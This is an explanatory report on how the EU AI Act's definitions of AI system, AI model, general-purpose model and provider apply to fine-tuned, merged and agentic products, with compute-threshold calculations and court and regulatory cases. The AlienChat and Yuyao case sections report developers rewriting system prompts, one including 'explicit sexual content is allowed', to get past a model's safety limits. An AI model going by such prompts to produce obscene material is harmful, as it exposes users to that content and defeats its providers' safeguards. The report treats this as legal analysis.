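# When AI systems fall between the categories that regulations define

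## How AI laws use definitions, and how a system can fall between them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties to things and roles that they define. The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of its articles depend on the long list of definitions in Article 3. The list has had to change with the technology from the start. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, before the Act was published in July 2024. Developers now retrain other companies' models, blend them, copy their behaviour and connect them to tools, and the results often match two of the Act's definitions or none.

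A law's definitions determine whether a duty exists, who bears it and which authority enforces it. For example, a firm that makes recruitment software might download an open model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to use. The firm might then train the model further on CVs and job advertisements, connect it to email and calendars so that it can write to candidates and book interviews, and sell the result to employers under its own name.

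Any special duties the firm has depend mainly on whether its product is "high-risk", the Act's category for uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example, so the firm's product probably qualifies. Those duties fall mainly on the "provider", which here is the firm.

Which authority supervises a system depends on who counts as the provider of the system and who counts as the provider of its model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or the same corporate group, developed both. Exceptions include regulated products and systems that police forces provide. If the model came from another company, a national authority normally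 supervises the system. The recruitment firm therefore answers to a national authority as long as the original developer still counts as the model's provider. If retraining the model made the firm its provider, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of the same product. The employers who buy it would stay under national supervision either way.

### Model, system, provider and deployer

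An *AI model* is the trained parameters, often billions of numbers, together with the architecture that uses them. The Act uses the term without defining it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an *AI system* as a "machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. In practice, it is one or more models plus an interface and other parts. A *general-purpose AI model* (GPAI model) is one that shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says this notion should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems" (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 97*).

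A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the developer of the open model is the provider of a GPAI model, the firm is the provider of a system, and the employers are deployers. If the firm also screens its own job applicants with the product, it is also a deployer.

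A model provider's duties depend on *placing on the market*, which means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or for free. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the developer who uploads it is the provider even if another company hosts the repository.

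### How developers change and combine models

*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on new data. The training software runs the model on batches of the firm's CVs and job advertisements, and after each batch it adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the model's predictions. The new data may be tiny compared with the original training text, but every parameter can change, so the resulting file differs from the original.

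*Low-rank adapters* are a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose one matrix, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the adapted model computes with W + BA. W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The firm can ship the adapter as a small separate file and leave the downloaded model untouched, or it can add BA into W and ship one altered model. The two products behave alike, which creates a difficulty for any rule that depends on whether somebody has "modified" a model.

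*Model merging* combines the parameters of two or more trained models. In the simplest version, each new parameter is a weighted average, αa + (1 − α)b, where a and b are the corresponding parameters of the two original models and α is between 0 and 1. Merging works best when the original models were trained from the same base model. It needs little or no further training, so the amount of computation used is a poor guide to how much the merged model differs from either original.

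*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different size and architecture, and it does not have to inherit any of the teacher's parameters. Access to the teacher's answers through a paid online service can be enough to train the student.

An *AI agent* can behave very differently from a chatbot even when the model's parameters are the same. Software around the model supplies a goal and a list of tools. The model produces a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. Memory is whatever the software stores between steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides such a system into eight layers, including the model, retrieval, memory, tools and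 action. What the recruitment product can do to a candidate depends heavily on its tools and permissions, which a record of how much training the model received would not show.

### Three ways of falling between categories

**No category fits.** The firm has changed a GPAI model, but the Act does not specify when a *downstream modifier*, someone who changes a model and is not acting for its original provider, becomes the provider of the changed version. The European Commission reserves that role for significant changes. Its first test is a threshold of one third of the original training compute, and the firm's fine-tuning would almost certainly fall far below that. The work does not count as the original developer's either, because the Commission's guidelines treat later development as part of a model's life only when the provider does it or has it done. A GPAI provider must publish a summary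 of the content it used for training, but on this reading no one has to include the firm's CVs in such a summary. The Commission knowingly accepted results of this kind because it did not think that every modification should create a new provider. The firm still has whatever duties attach to its system.

**Two categories fit at once.** A company that builds its own GPAI model into its own product has both model duties and system duties. This overlap is deliberate, since Recital 97 requires it. The model duties cover documentation, copyright and training content whatever the product is for, while the system duties depend mostly on how the product is used. Agents usually fall under both categories too, because the European Commission considers that an agent typically contains a GPAI model and is also an AI system.

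**A system can change category during its life.** Suppose a company sells a general writing assistant, and a customer adapts it to rank job applicants and resells it. The system is now high-risk, and the customer has become its provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), as set out on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the first company is no longer the provider of that specific system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

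A model can also change category while its parameters stay the same. The GPAI definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so release alone can bring a finished model into the category, though the scope of this exclusion is disputed. The most strictly regulated class of GPAI models includes those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that level of capability to change over time, so a model could meet the description at release but no longer meet it some years later.

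### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is *over-inclusive* when it covers cases that do not pose the problem the law addresses, and *under-inclusive* when it leaves out cases that do. The 2026 amendment fixed one definition of each kind.

The European Union's old definition of "safety component" was too broad. An AI system that is a safety component of certain regulated products counts as high-risk, and the old definition covered any component that "fulfils a safety function" without explaining the phrase. Legislators concluded that this could extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified. For example, software that schedules lifts to shorten waiting times runs inside a regulated product, so a cautious manufacturer might have treated it as a safety component. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce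 dangers to people's health and safety or to property. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency is therefore excluded, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, which makes any system a safety component whatever its purpose.

The original list of eight banned practices was under-inclusive because it did not expressly cover "nudification" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. The amendment added a ban on systems intended to generate such images or child sexual abuse material. A ban based only on intended purpose would have missed general image generators that people can easily use to make this material, so the amendment also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible.

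The amendment changed only one existing definition in Article 3, that of "safety component", and added two new ones, both for company sizes. It left the 2024 definitions of AI system, provider, deployer, placing on the market, substantial modification and general-purpose AI model unchanged, and did not define "AI model" or "AI agent". The term "Agentic AI" now appears in the Act in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

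### When the duties apply, and who interprets them

The Act takes effect in stages. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The general provisions, including the definitions, and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI duties |
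| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

According to the European Commission's guidance for GPAI providers, the enforcement powers that begin in August 2026 include fines. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

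For the recruitment firm, the postponement makes the date of first sale important. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's amendment, one unit lawfully sold before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A firm that starts selling in November 2027 and then doesn't change its product could avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, though, so the firm's exemption would depend on whether its next round of fine-tuning counts as a significant change in design, a phrase that Article 3 does not define.

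On questions like this, companies look to the European Commission's guidelines on GPAI models. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. They still matter because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Many of the figures that companies use to place themselves in a category, including the one-third test for modifiers, come from the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can revise these figures without new legislation. A firm that relies on such a figure knows how the Commission intends to act, but it cannot be sure that the Court would read the definition the same way.

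## AI model and AI system: where one ends and the other begins

The recruitment firm's product has six parts: a downloaded model, an adapter trained on CVs, a page of written instructions, a database of job advertisements, a filter that blocks abusive language, and a connection to the customer's calendar. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models concern only some of these parts, while the high-risk duties concern the whole product. The firm therefore needs to know where the model ends to tell whether it has modified the model and which parts the original developer's documentation should cover. The Act defines "AI system" at some length but does not define "AI model".

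### The seven elements of an AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split Article 3(1) into seven elements. An AI system:

1. is machine-based;
2. operates, by design, with varying levels of autonomy;
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has explicit or implicit objectives;
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
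6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can influence physical or virtual environments through those outputs.

Most of these elements exclude very little. All software runs on machines, and under the guidelines, machines include quantum computers and even biological systems that provide computing capacity. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Autonomy requires only some independence from people, so a program meets this requirement if it takes typed input and produces a result that nobody specified exactly.

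Only inference is left to distinguish AI from other software, and the guidelines call it an indispensable condition. They apply this condition to how developers build a system as well as how it runs. A system qualifies if its developers used machine learning, which learns from data, or "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have encoded.

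### Software that the Commission leaves out

The preamble to the Act distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems", and the guidelines base four exclusions on this distinction. The first covers systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, such as software that allocates bandwidth on a satellite. The second covers basic data processing, such as database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. The third covers classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that programmers write by hand. The fourth covers simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. The law firm Linklaters concluded that the guidelines should give some assurance to businesses that run "traditional" computing systems.

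That assurance is reliable for spreadsheets and dashboards, but less so for software that reasons or learns in simple ways, because the guidelines' statements about such software are hard to reconcile. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI, yet they exclude a chess program that uses minimax, a standard search method. The program looks ahead through possible moves, assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, and scores the resulting positions with handwritten rules. One paragraph describes early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a "prominent example" of AI, while a later paragraph mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems".

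Regression creates a bigger problem. Logistic regression estimates a probability from a weighted sum of inputs, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. The computer learns b and the weights w from past examples with known answers. This is supervised learning, which the guidelines count as an AI technique. Their example is a spam filter, which a developer can build with logistic regression. Yet the exclusion for optimisation mentions "linear or logistic regression methods" and says such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". A few paragraphs later, the guidelines define basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage.

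Suppose the recruitment firm replaced its language model with a logistic regression that scored applicants on their grades, years of experience and gaps in employment. If the exclusion covers regression itself, the product is no longer an AI system and the high-risk duties no longer apply, although it still ranks the same people for the same jobs. But the sentence may exclude only tools for speeding up regression, in which case the duties remain. The firm would be unwise to rely on the first reading, since the guidelines are not binding and warn against applying the definition mechanically.

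The exclusion for simple predictions goes further. It removes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, even if the system uses machine learning, although Article 3(1) contains no performance test. The European Commission had to set a limit somewhere, and the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems anyway, so a mistaken exclusion often makes no difference. It does make a difference in areas such as recruitment, where a crude scoring rule can lead to as many rejections as a sophisticated one.

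All of this concerns the boundary between AI systems and ordinary software. The guidelines expressly exclude the difference between AI systems and general-purpose AI models from their scope.

### The missing definition of a model

Recital 97 gives the most help in distinguishing an AI model from an AI system. It states that AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need "the addition of further components, such as for example a user interface" to become systems. Article 3(63) adds little, because it defines which models are general-purpose without defining what a model is.

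The technical step from model to system can be small. A few lines of code that read a question from the keyboard and print the answer are an interface. Many developers sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text and receive a reply. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, but an API also receives inputs and returns outputs. One could therefore describe the same online service as a model or a system.

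Some researchers reject the recital's premise that a model needs other components to be a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, cite a 2024 paper by Sharkey and colleagues in which a model can be a system on its own. Sun and colleagues themselves agree with the recital, arguing that a model alone neither receives anything from its surroundings nor acts on them.

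### How the word "model" changed its meaning

The EU's definition of "AI system" closely follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose AI definitions many governments and standards bodies have adapted. Sun and colleagues trace the OECD's ideas to the 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

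Russell and Norvig describe an agent that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. An "agent function" maps what the agent has perceived to an action. Some agents also have a "model of the world", or knowledge about how the world works. In a self-driving car, such a model might predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds, and a different part of the program would use the prediction to decide whether to brake.

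In 2019, the OECD's expert group distinguished a system's "operational logic", which turns sensor input into outputs, from its model, which the group defined as an "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment". The group changed one part of Russell and Norvig's account by putting a model at the core of every AI system, whereas they gave a world model only to some agents.

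The meaning of "AI model" shifted in 2022, when the OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems. Its simplified diagram put the label "AI model" where "operational logic" had been, although the text still described a model as a representation of the environment. In a car that brakes for cyclists, the model would be the part that predicts the cyclist's path according to the text, but the part that decides to brake according to the diagram.

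In a 2024 memorandum, the OECD adopted the broader meaning and called a model "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences". It counted decision trees, neural networks and other functions from inputs to outputs as models, but also repeated the older definition of a model as a representation. The OECD acknowledged that people interpret the word differently, and it deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system. EU legislators, whose final text converged with the OECD's, then attached separate legal duties to models and systems.

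The broader meaning suits today's language models better. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a model of its training text in the older sense. Fine-tuning such a model into a polite assistant makes it represent that text less accurately, but people still call it a model. The AI Act still has traces of the older usage. Recital 12 describes AI systems as able to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", so the system produces the model, whereas in recital 97 developers add parts to a model to make a system.

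Definitions of "AI model" are also less common than definitions of "AI system". Sun and colleagues reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896 they screened, and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The ratio is rough because the totals include some double counting, many definitions paraphrase earlier ones, and the search covered only English-language papers. The imbalance is still large, and Sun and colleagues attribute it to policymakers' long focus on systems.

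### A test based on trained parameters

Sun and colleagues turned the OECD's 2024 description into a test of which parts of an AI system belong to the model. At first, a part qualified if the system needs it to make inferences, training changes its parameters, and those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduced these three criteria to two: the part must be a component of the system and must consist of trained parameters.

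Under one proposed test, an AI model consists of its parameters and its architecture, in the narrow sense of the exact operations that turn inputs into outputs. The architecture is included because the parameters cannot compute anything without it. Everything else, including the configuration that connects the parts, belongs only to the system. The test is meant for neural networks and does not cover expert systems built from handwritten rules, which can be AI systems under the EU AI Act.

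| Part | Does it belong to the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | They are the trained parameters |
| Architecture | Yes | The parameters cannot produce outputs without it |
| Low-rank adapter | Yes | It holds trained parameters and works only with the base model |
| Mixture of experts | Yes, as a single model | The trained parts produce each output together |
| Activations | No | They are temporary results, computed anew for each input |
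| System prompt | No | It is text that the model receives as input |
| Retrieval database | No | It holds data, not trained parameters |
| Temperature | No | It is a setting that controls how randomly the system picks words |
| Input and output filters | Contestable | Some have trained parameters and some do not |

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation, like the recruitment firm's page of instructions. A *retrieval database* holds documents, such as the firm's job advertisements. The software searches these for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Both can greatly change what a product does without changing the model.

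A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a trained router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Sun and colleagues count it as a single model, though one could also regard it as a collection of models. They treat trained parts as one model when the parts can produce an inference only together.

The same rule covers adapters, so under the test the recruitment firm has changed the model whether or not it ships its adapter as a separate file. But an adapter cannot perform inference without its base model, so it is not a model by itself. The test does not settle whether someone who publishes only the adapter has supplied a model or part of one.

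### Contestable results and open questions

Much can depend on whether a filter counts as part of the model or part of the system. The firm's filter for abusive language might be a list of forbidden words, which would clearly belong to the system. It might instead be a small neural network trained on examples of abuse. Sun and colleagues answer "maybe" for such filters when they apply the test, but later describe output filters as components of the system, not the model.

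The two answers are compatible if a trained filter counts as a second model inside the same system. The filter infers whether a message is abusive, and it can do so without the language model. On this reading, retraining the filter changes the system but not the language model. If the filter were part of the language model, each update to the filter would modify a general-purpose model.

Many retrieval tools use a trained network to judge which documents resemble a question. Sun and colleagues treat a retrieval component as something that merely fetches data, and so not as a model. By their own criteria, however, the network is a model, though the documents it searches are not. Prompts can also be trained. In prompt tuning, the developer freezes the model and trains a short series of numbers that the software places in front of every input. Those numbers are trained parameters, so they would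 count as part of the model, while a written prompt with the same effect would not.

Companies don't use "model" and "system" consistently either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has used "system card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also covers safety filters in the product around the model. Sun and colleagues argue that a company that sells a bundle containing its model should still have a model provider's duties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is consistent with this view. It lists input and output filtering among suitable safety measures for models with systemic risk, so a model provider may have to build parts that lie outside its model.

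The paper does not decide whether an agent's tools belong to the system, and it treats a retrieval database as part of the system only if the developer has integrated it into the product. It also does not settle when a modified model becomes a new one, which depends on how much has changed as well as on what the model includes. One of its examples is a developer who replaces the activation functions, the simple formulas that a network applies between its layers, without changing any weights. This changes the model, since architecture is part of it, but the result may or may not be a new model.

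### The AlienChat convictions

Two developers in Shanghai created the companion app AlienChat in 2023 by combining a foreign company's language model with system prompts they had written. The prompts included the phrase "explicit sexual content is allowed", according to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026). The app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid. Examiners reviewed 12,495 chat segments from a random sample of 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, about 29%, as obscene. These came from 141 of the users. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted the developers of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

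The argument over causation largely concerned the boundary between model and system. The developers maintained that the model could already produce sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court blamed the system prompts, which it found had broken through the model's restrictions. For the appeal, a defence lawyer asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts would necessarily produce pornographic content. A useful experiment would keep the model fixed, vary the prompts and compare the results. It would also need an agreed line between the model and the prompts.

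The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held hearings in January and May 2026. According to a Southern Metropolis Daily story on the portal NetEase, *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (网易, 2026), an expert chosen by the court gave evidence mainly on whether the model had obvious defects. In its final judgment on 3 December 2026, the court changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials and left both sentences unchanged, according to a Beijing News report, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). The news came from a defendant's family and did not include the court's reasoning, so it is unclear how much the expert's evidence affected the judgment.

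A clearer definition would probably not have spared the people who built the system from punishment. Sun and colleagues apply their own test and reach the same conclusion as the trial court, because system prompts lie outside the model. The court also relied on Chinese rules that make providers of generative AI services responsible for the content, so it did not need to distinguish the model from the system.

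The categories that caused trouble were in the criminal law, so a better definition of a model would not have helped. 刘 recounts that police detained one developer for "producing" obscene materials, prosecutors charged him with "disseminating" them, the trial court went back to "producing", and the appeal court chose both.

Courts can also use technical terms loosely without changing the result. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026) covers a similar case in Yuyao, where six people received prison sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. They had rewritten system prompts to get around a model's safety limits, set up characters for users to choose, and added a function that generated obscene images. The judge described this as "training" the model into a criminal tool. Rewriting a prompt changes no trained parameters, so it is not training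 under the test of Sun and colleagues. The court's finding depended instead on the defendants' control over the output. Under the AI Act, the same loose wording could mislead, because a company can become the provider of a modified model by training it further but not, on that test, by writing prompts.

### ChatGPT in Italy

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT, which at the time ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for training on personal data. OpenAI restored the service in April after adding disclosures and ways for people to exercise their rights. It later received fines totalling €15 million. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the personal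 data used in earlier training.

The Garante aimed its suspension at the system, while a central complaint concerned the model. This mismatch did little to hinder the Garante, because the same company was responsible for both. A clearer definition would have mattered more if, for example, an Italian start-up had built the chatbot on a model licensed from OpenAI. The Garante could have closed the start-up's service, but the start-up could not have retrained the model or changed how OpenAI collected its data.

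Sun and colleagues would treat a dispute over training data as one about the model, and a dispute over data that the software retrieves during use as one about the system. That would direct each complaint to the company able to act on it. Their reasoning is a little strained, because training data is neither a component of the finished system nor a set of trained parameters, so it fails their own test. The division still assigns responsibility sensibly, because only the developer chooses what a model learns from. The definition does not help with the harder problem of what a regulator can demand once personal data has shaped the parameters and nobody can selectively remove it.

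### The Clearview AI settlement

Clearview AI, an American company, built a search engine for faces. Its software converts each photograph into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. By 2024 the company's database contained more than 50 billion facial images, collected from public websites and converted in this way. To identify a stranger, a customer uploads a picture, and the software looks for the stored vectors closest to that picture's vector. Under Sun and colleagues' test, the network that computes the vectors is the model, and the database is another part of the system.

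Clearview AI's settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (*ACLU v. Clearview AI*) restricted only the database. Clearview, which admitted no liability, could no longer give most private entities in the United States access to the database, or anyone in Illinois for five years. Elsewhere in the country it could still sell the recognition algorithm without the database. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the vectors as biometric data that remained linked to identifiable people, and Clearview can no longer operate there.

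A clearer definition would not have removed this difference. Sun and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences in privacy law, and their test does not determine whether a feature vector is biometric data. The American parties also did not need a definition to separate the two parts, since they could name the database in their agreement. Targeting the database was reasonable because a buyer of the algorithm alone would have to collect its own photographs before it could identify anyone. But Clearview had also trained its software on pictures taken from the web, and the settlement let the company keep the results of that training.

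## General-purpose model: measuring generality by training compute

The recruitment firm uses its downloaded model to read CVs, but the model can also translate, summarise reports and write computer code. Its original developer has a model provider's duties under the AI Act only if the model is "general-purpose". Article 3(63) defines that term by what a model can do. In practice, companies usually decide whether a model qualifies by estimating how much computation was used to train it.

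### The parts of the definition

The two main conditions, significant generality and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, are the hardest to apply because the Act sets no minimum for either. It does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, whether translating into French and translating into German are distinct tasks, or how well a model must perform a task to count as competent.

The remaining elements of the definition exclude fewer models. The word "including" makes training on large amounts of data with "self-supervision" an example, not a requirement. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word in a text. Developers must be able to integrate the model into a variety of systems or applications, as they can with most models available for download or through an API. The definition applies however the provider places the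 model on the market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Under recital 98 of the preamble, models with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on "a large amount of data", should count as general and competent at a wide range of tasks. The recital does not specify how much data that is.

### Why the Commission counts operations

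The European Commission decided it could not list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, because such models have too many uses. In April 2025 its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* rejected benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as "too immature" for reliable classification. The Commission also wanted a test that small companies could easily apply to themselves.

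Its guidelines of July 2025 therefore contain an *indicative criterion*, a simple test that gives a first answer and that the facts of a case can override. A model should count as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or it can generate images or video from text.

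The second condition is based on the view that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. The European Commission accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because it considers their output flexible enough.

Training compute, the number of operations spent on training, reflects both a model's size and the amount of data it learned from, so the Commission can set one threshold instead of two. The Commission still calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and its guidelines leave open the use of benchmarks in future.

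### How to calculate training compute

For many large language models, a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

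The annex to the guidelines applies the formula to several unnamed models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and processed 3.3 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model A is therefore below the threshold. Model C is above it, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it processed 36 trillion tokens, even though it has only 600 million parameters. Recital 98 suggests the opposite classification, since it mentions a billion parameters, and Model A has almost four times that many while Model C has fewer. A court might give the recital more weight than the guidelines because the legislators wrote it.

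The formula also treats repeated data like new data. Model G processed the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and every pass counts in full, although later passes usually improve a model less.

Providers can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. For Model B, an image generator, the annex uses 200,000 chip-hours, a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The result is about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the threshold. At 45% utilisation it would be 9.7 × 10^22, just under. The European Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%, so the calculation can't establish which side of the threshold a model this close to it falls on.

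### The Commission's own test cases

In the guidelines, the Commission applies the criterion to ten hypothetical models. In the cases where it finds that a model is not general-purpose, it assumes that the model can competently do only a narrow set of tasks.

| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
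| Trained on text, with few abilities | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates text | No |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates speech | No |
| Sharpens images, or fills in missing parts (two cases) | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, according to the guidelines | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Models the weather or physical systems | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
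| Writes music from text prompts | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech | No |
| Generates sound effects | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it produces poor-quality speech | No |

In six of the ten cases, the Commission overrides the criterion's result. The Commission presumably chose the cases to illustrate the criterion's limits, so this is not evidence that it fails 60% of the time. But for specialised models, the result still depends on the original question of what counts as a wide range of tasks. A transcription model that could also translate and summarise speech would be hard to classify.

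The image cases don't fit the criterion's wording, because it requires a model to generate images from text and a sharpening tool starts with an image. The reasoning may be left over from the April draft, which covered any model that could generate images, but the result is the same either way.

Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it is general and widely competent. The final guidelines give no example, but the April draft described a similar exception, a model trained only on speech. The model fell outside the draft's criterion because it generated neither text nor images, but benchmarks showed that it could do much the same tasks as general-purpose text models, and the draft treated it as general-purpose. The final criterion covers speech directly.

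A developer with a small model therefore cannot rely on the compute figure alone. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, also concluded that smaller, more efficient variants of a large model remain general-purpose if the larger model met the test.

Models that only write code are another uncertain case. The April draft allowed their developers to argue that coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines dropped this example and specified that "text" includes code, without explaining whether developers can still make that argument.

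### From 10^22 to 10^23

The April draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. Both figures were meant to represent the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters. By the formula above, training such a model uses 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion.

The European Commission raised the figure because it changed its reference models. Several of the earlier ones had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but universities and non-profit organisations had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. A research model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP was as general in July as it had been in April, so the new figure reflects a judgment about whom to regulate as well as a measurement of generality.

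Even the higher threshold covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

### The second tier: systemic risk

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant impact across the EU. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security threats. These duties apply even if the model is open source.

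A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This figure is a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models and, unlike that threshold, is set in the Act itself. To change it, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a legal measure that amends specified parts of a law.

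The cumulative count covers more than the formula does, including the computation used to generate artificial training data that is not publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Special rules apply to merged and distilled models.

Providers have to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that they will meet it. Given the 30% margin, a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could actually use 1.04 × 10^25, so the guidelines tell providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their use.

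### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not present systemic risk despite its training compute. The usual argument would be that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or predicted benchmark results and details such as the model's size, data and expected use of tools. Citing safeguards is not a valid argument, because the European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still presents risks that its provider must manage.

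The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

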